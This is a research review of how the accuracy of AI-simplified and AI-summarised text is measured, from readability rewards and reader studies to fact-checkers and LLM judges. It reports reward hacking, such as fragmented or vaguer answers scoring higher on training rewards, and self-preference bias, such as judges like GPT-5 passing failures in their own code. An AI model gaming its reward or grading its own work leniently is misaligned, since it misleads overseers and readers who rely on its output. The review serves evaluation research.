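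They also trained versions of the model with one part of the reward removed. Without the fluency reward, a passage about a Mars rover became fragments such as "The of.. To mark." Short fragments like these can improve a readability score, as Tanprasert and Kauchak showed by adding full stops at random. Without the salience reward, the model left out that the rover had spent 3,000 days on Mars. Without the simplicity reward, its text was harder to read than the original.

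The full system lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of all 500 test paragraphs, while professional editors lowered it for 87%. But on Lexile, a readability measure that was not part of the training reward, the system improved only 72% of the paragraphs, compared with 79% for the editors. The system therefore looked better than the editors on the formula used to train it, but not on an independent measure. Its rewrites did help readers, who answered questions about them 18% faster than about the originals without needing more attempts.

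Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the system still produced false statements despite these guardrails. In one article, a librarian says of her work during the pandemic, "We didn't used to do videos a lot". The system wrote "We didn't do videos a lot", which loses the point that the library now makes them. The rewrite adds no names and is nearly as long as the original, so neither guardrail would catch it. Version B of the warfarin sentence would also pass both.

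Qiu and colleagues trained three newer open models with a simpler reward:

reward = −( α × |grade − 6| + β × share of medical terms + γ × trivial )

The grade is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the medical terms come from a list of 2,058, and "trivial" is 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Aiming for grade 6 instead of the lowest possible grade removes the incentive to keep splitting sentences. But no part of the reward depends on whether the answer is true. Versions A and B have the same grade and the same medical terms, so they would get the same reward whatever the weights.

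The more effective of two training methods directed more of its feedback at the medical terms. It cut the average reading grade level by 41% and the share of medical terms by 73%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test often fell, especially for questions about facts and advice. In one answer about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but merged several other classes, including fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. Naming each drug would have raised the share of medical terms, so the vaguer answer scored higher on the reward.

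*Right at My Level* (2026) describes Re-RIGHT, a multilingual system whose reward depends partly on how well a rewrite preserves the source's meaning. The system scores this using entailment, the relation in which one statement must be true if another is. The reward also includes a score for coherence and a measure of how many of the content words suit the reader's level, which gives credit only for improvement over the original.

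An entailment check should penalise Version B because the source contradicts it, but whether the check catches omissions depends on its direction. "Some combinations of medicines raise the risk of bleeding" follows from the warfarin sentence, so it would pass a test of whether the source supports the rewrite, even though it omits the advice. Testing whether the rewrite also supports the source would expose the omission, but it would also penalise the cuts that a good plain-language summary has to make.

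## Do human readers and AI judges notice errors in fluent text?

Replacing the automatic scores with people or AI judges solves only part of the problem. Both can take meaning into account, but people often judge a text without checking its source, and AI judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them.

### Why easy text can seem true

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes something in. People often treat that ease as information about the thing itself, so statements that are easy to process tend to seem truer. Repetition has a similar effect: people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have met it before, even without evidence for it. Relying on ease is reasonable when most of what people read is accurate. But it can't help a patient choose between Versions A and B of the warfarin advice, which are equally easy to read, and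 it may make either one more convincing than the denser source sentence.

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) tested the related question of whether simpler wording changes what readers think of the scientists behind a text. In the study, 274 people recruited online read summaries of papers from the general science journal *PNAS*. For each paper, each person was randomly shown either the scientists' own summary for non-specialists or a simpler one by GPT-4. On a seven-point scale, readers of GPT-4's versions rated the scientists as more credible (4.72 compared with 4.47) and more trustworthy (4.70 compared with 4.42), but slightly less intelligent (5.00 compared with 5.15).

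That experiment used only five pairs of summaries. When Markowitz repeated it with 20 pairs and 250 new participants, the differences in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than 0.1 points and were no longer significant. The effect on trust is therefore small, or depends on the text. He asked participants about the authors, not about whether particular statements were true, so the experiments don't show how many false statements a reader would accept.

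### Ratings compared with understanding

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested whether readers' opinions of a summary match what they learn from it. They randomly chose 50 biomedical abstracts from a collection that pairs each abstract with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract. Four prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one asked for all four, and one set no particular goal.

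The readers were 150 people in the United States who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. None had medical training or had taken graduate courses in biology. For each summary, a reader went through three stages:

1. The reader answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the summary's simplicity and coherence.
2. With the summary hidden, the reader wrote down as much of it as they could remember.
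3. With the summary and the original abstract side by side, the reader rated informativeness, faithfulness and the usefulness of any added background.

The four kinds of measure gave different answers.

| Measure | Human-written summaries compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Three readability formulas | All six GPT-4 versions scored as significantly easier |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | About equal, except that one GPT-4 version did worse on background |
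| Multiple-choice questions | Readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more accurately |
| Recall | No significant difference |

An evaluator using the formulas would have preferred any of GPT-4's versions, and one using the ratings would have had little reason to choose. Only the questions showed that readers had understood the human-written summaries better. The formulas didn't even find a significant difference between the human-written summaries and the technical abstracts. The ratings had surprises too, since the summaries that GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest scores for simplicity. (In their discussion, Guo and colleagues also count recall as evidence for the human-written summaries, but their results don't support that.)

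They then checked which measures predicted how well a person answered the questions. The table shows the estimated change in comprehension score when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.04 is four percentage points.

| Measure | Change in comprehension | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.016 to 0.079 |
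| Readers' rating of simplicity | 0.037 | 0.004 to 0.071 |
| QAEval | 0.039 | 0.013 to 0.065 |
| Two coherence scores from language models | 0.032 and 0.033 | 0.006 to 0.059 |
| Perplexity | 0.014 | −0.012 to 0.041 |
| BLEU | 0.007 | −0.019 to 0.034 |
| SARI | −0.016 | −0.042 to 0.010 |

QAEval generates questions and answers from a reference text, then tests whether another model can find the right answers in the summary. It was the only one of the ten automatic measures with a significant link to comprehension after correction for multiple tests. Perplexity had no detectable link. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the intervals overlap and the coherence scores narrowly missed significance. QAEval also resembles the comprehension test, since both ask questions about the content.

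Readers' ratings of the summaries predicted comprehension slightly, and faithfulness was the strongest predictor. But the ratings predicted comprehension too weakly to show that the human-written summaries worked better overall.

The crowd sample limits what these results can show. Three quarters of the readers had at least a bachelor's degree, a much larger share than in the US population, so they may have coped better than typical patients would. Many may also have been careless. Of 1,346 complete responses, only 459 remained after Guo and colleagues removed readers who failed an attention check or were unusually fast or slow. The table above uses only those 459, but the comparison between human-written and GPT-4 summaries uses all 1,346. Some readers called themselves experts on the topic, although the study recruited people without medical training, and these self-described experts had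 the lowest accuracy on the questions.

The study also provides little direct evidence about errors. Guo and colleagues report no expert check of the summaries, so the gap in comprehension could come from mistakes, omissions or less helpful explanations. They say the cause is unclear.

### A study that favoured the AI summaries

Markowitz reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 250 people. Each read five summaries, answered a multiple-choice question about each one and then described the research in their own words. On an index combining the two tests, people understood the research better after reading GPT-4's summaries than after reading the authors' own. But the gain came almost entirely from the written descriptions. On the multiple-choice question, his statistical model's estimates correspond to roughly 65% correct for GPT-4's summaries and 60% for the authors' own, a difference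 that was not significant.

| | Guo and colleagues | Markowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | Plain-language summaries from biomedical journals | *PNAS* authors' summaries for non-specialists |
| Choice of texts | 50 abstracts at random | 20 pairs that differed most in their use of common words |
| Multiple-choice questions | Three, the same for all seven versions | One, answerable from either version |
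| Free-text task | Recall, scored by overlap with the summary's words | Description, graded by GPT-4 and GPT-4o |

Three of these differences probably favoured the AI summaries in Markowitz's study. The first is that they were compared with human-written summaries that were hard to read. *PNAS* summaries are meant to suit scientists from other fields, but a sample of 800 had an average Flesch Reading Ease of 12.9, far harder than the *Harvard Law Review*, which Flesch scored at 32. GPT-4's versions were still very hard, averaging 17.6, but Markowitz picked the pairs with the largest gap in their use of common words.

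The question format mattered too. Google's Gemini wrote each question so that a reader could answer it from either summary, so a summary could not lose points for leaving something out. In the other study, a summary that left out the methods could make the question on methods harder.

Two OpenAI models graded the written descriptions without being told which summary each person had read. One of them, GPT-4, had also written the AI summaries. If AI judges give familiar wording higher grades, readers who repeated GPT-4's phrases may have scored higher. Markowitz did not compare the grades with human ones, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

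The two results are compatible, since GPT-4 may explain research better than experts writing for other scientists but worse than people writing for the public. Neither study planted false statements in the summaries to see whether readers would notice them.

### Useful answers with poor citations

AI search engines offer a more direct test, because they cite sources that someone can check. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports a Stanford University audit of four of them. The researchers sent each one 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators rated how fluent and useful each answer was, from 1 to 5, before checking its citations, so the ratings reflect the impression of a reader who hasn't looked at the sources.

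| System | Fluency | Usefulness | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Average fluency was 4.48, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. That figure would be 65% without YouChat, which rarely cited anything but got the highest ratings for both fluency and usefulness.

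Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. The correlation comes from only four pairs of averages, so it is not strong evidence that people prefer badly sourced answers. The usual 95% confidence interval for a sample that small runs from almost −1 to slightly above 0.

Their explanation is that systems that copied or closely paraphrased web pages had accurate citations, because copied text nearly always matches its source, but often failed to answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which it cited accurately but which were of little use. Systems that departed further from their sources had more room to write relevant, fluent answers and also to make unsupported claims.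 This explanation doesn't require readers to like errors.

Liu and colleagues measured whether a reader could verify each sentence, not whether it was true. They counted every uncited statement about the world as unsupported, even if it was obvious.

Later audits still find many unsupported statements. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined newer search engines and "deep research" systems, which run long searches and write reports. It used an AI judge whose verdicts had been compared with those of human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, no better than the 2023 range, although the questions were different and included contested topics. Deep research systems were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

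The most recent figure is for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one claim in nine lacked support from the cited sources. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which classed about 11% of 98,020 separate claims as insufficiently supported. It notes that limits in how the researchers retrieved pages and settled verdicts affect the number.

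An 11% rate of unsupported claims is much lower than the 48.5% of sentences without full support in 2023, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because a sentence can contain several claims and fails if any one of them is unsupported. If 11% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, about 30% of sentences with three claims and 69% of answers with ten would contain at least one unsupported claim, so readers would still need to check a typical answer.

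### AI judges and predictable text

An AI judge can read a source and a summary in seconds, which makes it an obvious replacement for human raters. But the judge is a language model, and it may favor text it finds predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one.

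Wataoka and colleagues studied self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote in 94.5% of cases when people had preferred GPT-4's own answer, but in only 42.5% when people had preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 as a judge chose its own. Neither answer contained an obvious error, and the researchers found that GPT-4's bias was often about style.

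To see whether predictability could explain the bias, they took four steps:

1. For each pair of answers, they calculated the perplexity of both under the judge model, given the user's question.
2. They subtracted one perplexity from the other and sorted the pairs into groups by the size of the difference.
3. In each group, they counted how often the judge chose the first answer.
4. They did the same for the human votes and compared the two patterns.

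People also choose low-perplexity answers somewhat more often, since those answers are sometimes better, so a judge shows bias when it favors them more strongly than people do. Four of the six open models did this, as did later Llama models. Most of the judges were about as likely to choose a low-perplexity answer from another model as one of their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that the bias is toward low perplexity, and that a model's own text tends to have the lowest perplexity.

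If they are right, an AI judge without the source could rate "once a day" higher in the weekly tablet example for the same reason a scoring model would. But most of the six models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. The researchers also left out GPT-4, the most biased judge in their study, because they could not obtain its perplexity scores.

### Is perplexity the cause?

Researchers have used several kinds of measures to show that many AI models overrate their own output when they act as judges. They still disagree about how much of this bias perplexity explains.

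Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied language bias in AI judges, another bias suspected to come from a preference for low-perplexity text. They showed judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. Most judges preferred the English answer, whether or not it was correct. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Language still affected the judges' preferences when the two answers had equal perplexity.

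Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on errors that a program can confirm. Each judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test, rather than choosing between answers. The table shows how often judges passed text or code that had failed a criterion.

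| Judge | Instructions, own output | Instructions, unrelated models | Code tests, own output | Code tests, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1% | 70.6% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 1.9% |

Several judges missed most instruction violations, regardless of who wrote the text. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code overall, but it was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in code by unrelated models. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5 was still mostly 7 to 15 times as likely to miss failures in its own code. The ratio fell to 0 only among the easiest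 outputs.

They then tested perplexity. For each judge, they sorted all the outputs, its own and other models', into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio of wrongly passed criteria within each group. If perplexity explained the bias, the ratio should be about 1 in every group. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratios were:

| Test | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
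|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| Code | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |

Matching for perplexity left a clear bias on code, a very slight one on medical advice and none on instructions. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable results. This is some evidence, though not strong, that perplexity isn't the whole explanation, at least for code. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, so a judge's own texts could still have had lower perplexity than the others in it. The test also covered only the nine open models, so it left out GPT-5, just as the earlier study left out GPT-4.

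Recognition is another possible cause. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether they had written each piece of code. The ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own code that they correctly identified and 0.72 for their own code that they did not. Familiar text is presumably both more predictable and easier to recognise, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

Style also affects how much AI judges favor their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias as the difference between the win rate a judge gave its own answers and the rate a panel of three strong models gave them. For a small Llama model, the bias fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 after another model rewrote all the answers in the same lively style, with little change to their content. Larger models were less biased in these tests, at 2.1 points for a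 Qwen model with 14 billion parameters compared with 41.7 for one with 0.5 billion. However, GPT-5's verdicts on its own code show that large, capable models can still be biased.

Using several judges helps. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different companies, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to about 4. But on criteria that every model's output had failed, the judges still agreed with one another more often than chance would predict. They tended to pass the same failures, and adding judges can't expose an error that most of them miss.

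## How is accuracy measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing a text with something outside it, such as its source, a human-written summary or a medical textbook. They use five main methods. Automatic versions do much better than guessing, but the highest-scoring checker on the main benchmark accepts 23% of unsupported claims, and many methods can't detect omissions.

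| Method | What it compares the text with | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Sentences or passages of the source | A probability that the source supports the text |
| Question answering | Answers taken from the source or from a human-written summary | The share of answers that match |
| Claim decomposition | The source, or passages that a search finds in a reference collection | The share of claims with support |
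| AI judge | The source, included in the prompt | A verdict or rating, often with reasons |
| Expert annotation | The source, read by a person | Ratings or labelled errors |

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early models worked badly on whole documents because their training data was mostly pairs of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the source. A strong entailment model, given the whole document and summary at once, estimated the probability of entailment at 0.91.

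Their solution has four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of one source sentence and one summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest entailment score, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these scores.

In the example, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. For the warfarin advice, suppose the model gives Version A's two sentences 0.96 and 0.94, and Version B's 0.02 and 0.01. Version A then averages 0.95 and Version B 0.015.

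AlignScore works similarly but divides the source into passages of about 350 tokens, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). Longer passages help when a summary sentence combines facts from neighbouring source sentences, because no single source sentence would support it.

Averaging can hide errors here, as it does with perplexity. If 19 sentences score 0.95 each and one false sentence scores 0.02, the average is still 0.90. An evaluator who also looks at the lowest sentence score would find the error.

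Laban and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 74.4% for a trained version of their method on six sets of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

### Question answering

Some methods turn one text into questions, answer them from another text and compare the answers. Questions drawn from the generated text check whether the source supports it. Questions drawn from the source, or from a human-written summary of it, check whether the generated text left anything out.

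QAEval, one of the measures that Guo and colleagues tested, takes its questions from a human-written summary. A program picks out the noun phrases in that summary, and for each one, a model writes a question with that phrase as the answer (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020, *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*). The score is the share of questions that another model answers correctly from the generated summary.

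If the questions came from the warfarin source sentence instead of the human-written summary, one might be "What should patients taking warfarin not take?" The correct answer is "ibuprofen". Version B names no drug to avoid, so an accurate model would find no answer in it. A model that mainly matches words could pick out "ibuprofen" anyway, giving Version B full credit on the question where its error is most dangerous. The words that make Version B false, "can" and "less", are not noun phrases, so no question has them as its answer.

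Deutsch and colleagues designed QAEval to measure how much of the right content a summary contains, not to catch false statements, and for simplicity they assumed that the summaries were faithful. In a check on 20 human-written summaries, its questions covered 91% of the content units that experts had marked by hand. They missed some modifiers. For example, a question about who was arrested, with the answer "a Turkish novelist", doesn't separately test the novelist's nationality.

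### Claim decomposition

*FActScore* (2023) uses claim decomposition, and Ramesh and colleagues used it to find the share of supported claims in each article. Version B contains two claims, that patients on warfarin can take ibuprofen and that taking both makes bleeding less likely. The source supports neither, so Version B scores 0, while Version A scores 1.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims also shows where an error is. A sentence might correctly describe warfarin as a drug that slows clotting but wrongly call it safe with ibuprofen, and a claim-level check would pass the first claim and fail the second. But careless splitting can create errors. "If you take warfarin, do not take ibuprofen" might become "Do not take ibuprofen", which is wrong for most people and isn't what the original sentence meant.

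*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, the evidence doesn't contradict itself, and every claim matters equally. The last is the hardest to accept in medicine. A ten-claim drug leaflet whose only error is to say that patients can take ibuprofen scores 0.9, the same as one whose only error is the year the drug was approved.

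Weighting all claims equally can also hide where checkers fail. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese test of 1,913 claims taken from answers to questions about misleading social media posts. All six language models tested were less accurate at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking supplementary ones.

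Later versions of the method include SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used these three and FActScore to check summaries against external knowledge sources instead of the original document. This tests factuality, so it can miss a faithfulness error, such as a true figure that the document never reported.

### AI judges given the source

An AI judge with the source in its prompt can check a whole text in one step. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, gave two models a news article and a summary and asked whether the summary contained any information the article did not support. The models had to give a reason and the exact words at fault, or "none". For Version B, a good judge would quote "can take" and explain that the source forbids the combination.

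Some language-model judges list every error with a severity from 1 to 5, then score the whole text. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested whether the score depended on the list. They edited the lists that three open models had written and had each model score the text again. One edit added an error of the highest severity that covered the entire text and described the text as completely compromised. On a set of news summaries rated for factual consistency, this changed the score in only 24% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. Some scores couldn't change because they were already at the minimum, but the results still show that a judge's list of errors can be a poor explanation of its score. Calculating the score from the listed errors avoids the mismatch. Terentowicz and colleagues mention one measure that does this,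 TIGERScore, but it agrees less well with human ratings.

A more expensive judge model is not always more accurate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight models judge whether a cited page supports a claim. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the confidence intervals all overlapped.

### Expert annotation

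Experts can judge meaning and consequences together, and many annotation schemes ask them to sort errors into categories. Laban and colleagues describe two such datasets of summaries. Polytope has eight types of error, five for accuracy and three for fluency. FRANK has seven types in three groups: errors within a statement, errors in how statements connect, and content that cannot be verified from the source. Version B's errors belong to the first of these groups, because it reverses both the permission and the effect. Categories let an evaluator treat a reversed warning as more serious than a misspelt name.

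The Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track used expert ratings on a larger scale. Teams entered systems that rewrote medical abstracts sentence by sentence for the public. Science writers scored the 2023 entries −1, 0 or 1 on each quality, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100 (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*). Accuracy had two parts, faithfulness and completeness. Raters judged faithfulness against the abstract, not medical consensus.

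Version B would get the highest score for fluency and the lowest for faithfulness. Raters gave 98% of the 2023 outputs a perfect fluency score, so the organisers replaced that rating with one for brevity in 2024. They kept separate ratings for accuracy and completeness.

### Measuring what a text leaves out

A check of what a text says can't reveal what it doesn't say. Suppose a leaflet about warfarin has eight key points and a summary makes five claims:

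| Key point in the source | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| Warfarin slows blood clotting | Yes |
| Take it once a day | Yes |
| Take it at the same time each day | Yes |
| Have regular blood tests | Yes |
| Tell your dentist that you take it | Yes |
| Do not take ibuprofen | No |
| Get help at once after a blow to the head | No |
| Tell your doctor if you might be pregnant | No |

The source supports all five claims, so the summary's precision is 5/5, or 1. SummaC, FActScore and an AI judge asked only about unsupported content could all give it a perfect or nearly perfect score. The summary's recall, the share of key points it covers, is 5/8, or 0.625. Cutting the summary to its first claim would leave precision at 1 but reduce recall to 0.125. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer.

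*QuestEval* (2021) combines both directions. Questions from the summary give its precision, questions from the source give its recall, and the final score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the leaflet, if each point becomes one question, the score is 2 × 1 × 0.625 ÷ 1.625, or 0.77. *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains that QuestEval also weights the source questions by importance, so failing to answer an important one lowers the score more. If the three safety warnings each had a weight of 3 and the other points a weight of 1, recall would be 5/14, or 0.36, and the final score 0.53.

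The result depends heavily on the choice of key points and weights. QuestEval's weights come from a trained model, which may give a short warning near the end of a leaflet less weight than the opening paragraph, even though the warning matters more. Questions about every detail would penalise sensible cuts. Someone who knows the subject can solve both problems by listing what readers need, but this takes time. The multiple-choice test by Qiu and colleagues took a similar approach. Measures of completeness are still less developed than measures of precision. *FActScore* left recall for future work in 2023, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark for factual completeness.

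### Accuracy scores that reward copying

Some accuracy measures have worked partly by rewarding a surface feature of the text. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined two entailment-based measures of faithfulness, FactCC and DAE, on news summaries from 16 systems. They compared the scores with human ratings and with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its source. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, and DAE's at 0.38 and 0.76.

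Copying is a reasonable clue to accuracy, because copied sentences usually match their source. But deleting one word from the warfarin source gives "Patients taking warfarin should take ibuprofen, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding." Every word of this dangerous sentence appears in the source, compared with half the words of Version A.

Durmus and colleagues then checked whether the measures ranked the more faithful of two systems higher. They looked separately at the systems that paraphrased the most and still got high human ratings for faithfulness. Each figure is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

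| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New measure trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE were no better than density at ranking all the systems, and all three failed on the group that included the best modern systems. Training a measure to ignore density helped, but its score of 59% is only modestly better than guessing.

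The same study found a related problem in trained measures that score chatbot replies for general quality. On one dataset, the measure MAUDE correlated more strongly with perplexity (0.37) than with human ratings (0.30). On another, a simple combination of perplexity and length predicted human ratings better than any of the three trained measures. An evaluator who switches from perplexity to a trained measure may therefore keep some of perplexity's weaknesses.

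Newer and larger checkers still favor copied wording, as FactCC and DAE did. Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them in *Verify with Caution*, including GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter specialist called Bespoke-MiniCheck, on 11 datasets. They grouped claims by the share of two-word sequences that also appeared in the source. When that share was high, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers, and when it was low, they rejected many claims that the source did support. This bias is a serious problem for plain-language writing, which deliberately replaces the source's wording, because an accurate rewrite could score worse than a copied passage with one wrong word.

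Checkers that read a long document in pieces can also misjudge a claim that combines facts from distant parts. Godbole and Jia had Bespoke-MiniCheck read documents in pieces of about 500 words. In 8 of 11 datasets, this changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of the claims whose wording matched several pieces together better than any single piece.

### True explanations that the source doesn't contain

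A check against the source alone treats definitions and background added to a good plain-language summary as unsupported. If Version A began "Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting", the sentence would be true and useful, but the check would count it as unsupported because the original warning doesn't contain it.

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) measured how common such additions are. Annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences compared 200 human-written summaries with the research abstracts they explained, and classified 44% of the 2,740 sentences as explanations that added new content. The annotators' agreement on this classification had a kappa of only 0.43, so the distinction is not always clear.

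You and Guo's measure, also called PlainQAFact, first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation. It checks simplifications against the abstract alone. For explanations, it also searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. It then writes questions about the sentence, answers them from the evidence and scores how closely the answers match the sentence. You and Guo assumed that every sentence in the 200 summaries was true because the researchers who wrote the abstracts had also written the summaries, so a good measure should give them all high scores.

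| Sentences | Abstract only | With the search for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifications | 63.3 | Not applicable |
| Explanations | 30.5 | 44.6 |
| All | 50.6 | 56.0 |

Searching reduced the unfair penalty for explanations but left a large gap. All the sentences were presumed true, so these results can't show whether the measure catches false explanations, and a measure that gave every sentence full marks would have ranked first.

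Treating disagreement with a reference answer as proof of falsehood can distort tests of the tools that check accuracy. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some benchmarks label statements by whether they agree with a reference answer, but present those labels as measures of factual correctness. Most of the resulting errors are correct statements labelled as hallucinations.

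### Reference-based scores and expert ratings

The PLABA organisers also tested whether automatic scores agreed with their experts. They had four people write a plain-language version of each of the 400 test abstracts, then compared the systems' output with all four versions using SARI, BLEU and similar measures. Most evaluations have only one reference, so this test gave the automatic scores a better chance than usual. The table shows four of the 2023 entries, all scored from 0 to 100.

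| System | SARI | BLEU | Expert rating for accuracy | Expert rating for simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoschAI_1 | 44.7 | 58.5 | 94.9 | 88.9 |
| BeeManc_1 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| MasonNLP_1 | 39.5 | 42.4 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| PLABA_1 | 35.9 | 29.0 | 94.9 | 90.8 |

PLABA_1, the organisers' own system, used a prompted language model. It had the lowest SARI and BLEU scores of the four systems but tied for the highest accuracy. BeeManc_1 had a higher SARI score but was much less accurate. Ondov and colleagues found that SARI and SAMSA, the two measures designed for text simplification, had the weakest correlations with the expert ratings. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, correlated with those ratings much more strongly.

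Four references capture only a few of the many good ways to rewrite a medical sentence. Word-overlap scores also give little weight to a single word that reverses a warning. In 2024 the organisers stopped writing references and spent the money on more expert ratings, which covered all 19 entries. Accuracy that year ranged from 74.4 to 97.7. Accuracy and completeness ratings were correlated, but neither was strongly correlated with simplicity. The most accurate entry, UAmsterdam_2, scored only 48.8 for simplicity.

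### The best current checkers

The main public test of automatic checkers is LLM-AggreFact. Each of its 29,320 test claims, drawn from 11 datasets, is paired with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, experts labelled all the datasets. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 datasets.

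In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.5% for a system they sell. It splits each claim into parts, questions models from three providers about them, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree. On 15 November 2026, the five highest averages on the public leaderboard ranged from 78.5% to 79.5%. These all fall within GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so the systems are nearly tied. Progress has been slow. *ThinknCheck* (2026) lists 75.3% for GPT-4 and 77.4% for an earlier 7-billion-parameter checker.

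The averages hide large differences between datasets. GauntletScore got 90.6% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialists' questions, where no leading system scored above 61%. Heavy paraphrase still causes false alarms. GauntletScore accepted 95% of the supported summaries of CNN news articles, but only 65% of those in a set of one-sentence summaries that reword their sources heavily.

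The CNN set most resembles checking a whole summary, because each "claim" is a summary of several sentences, usually with at most one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries and missed the other 24. One of its component models, judging each summary in a single step, caught 21. Much of the gain came from reading the summaries one sentence at a time.

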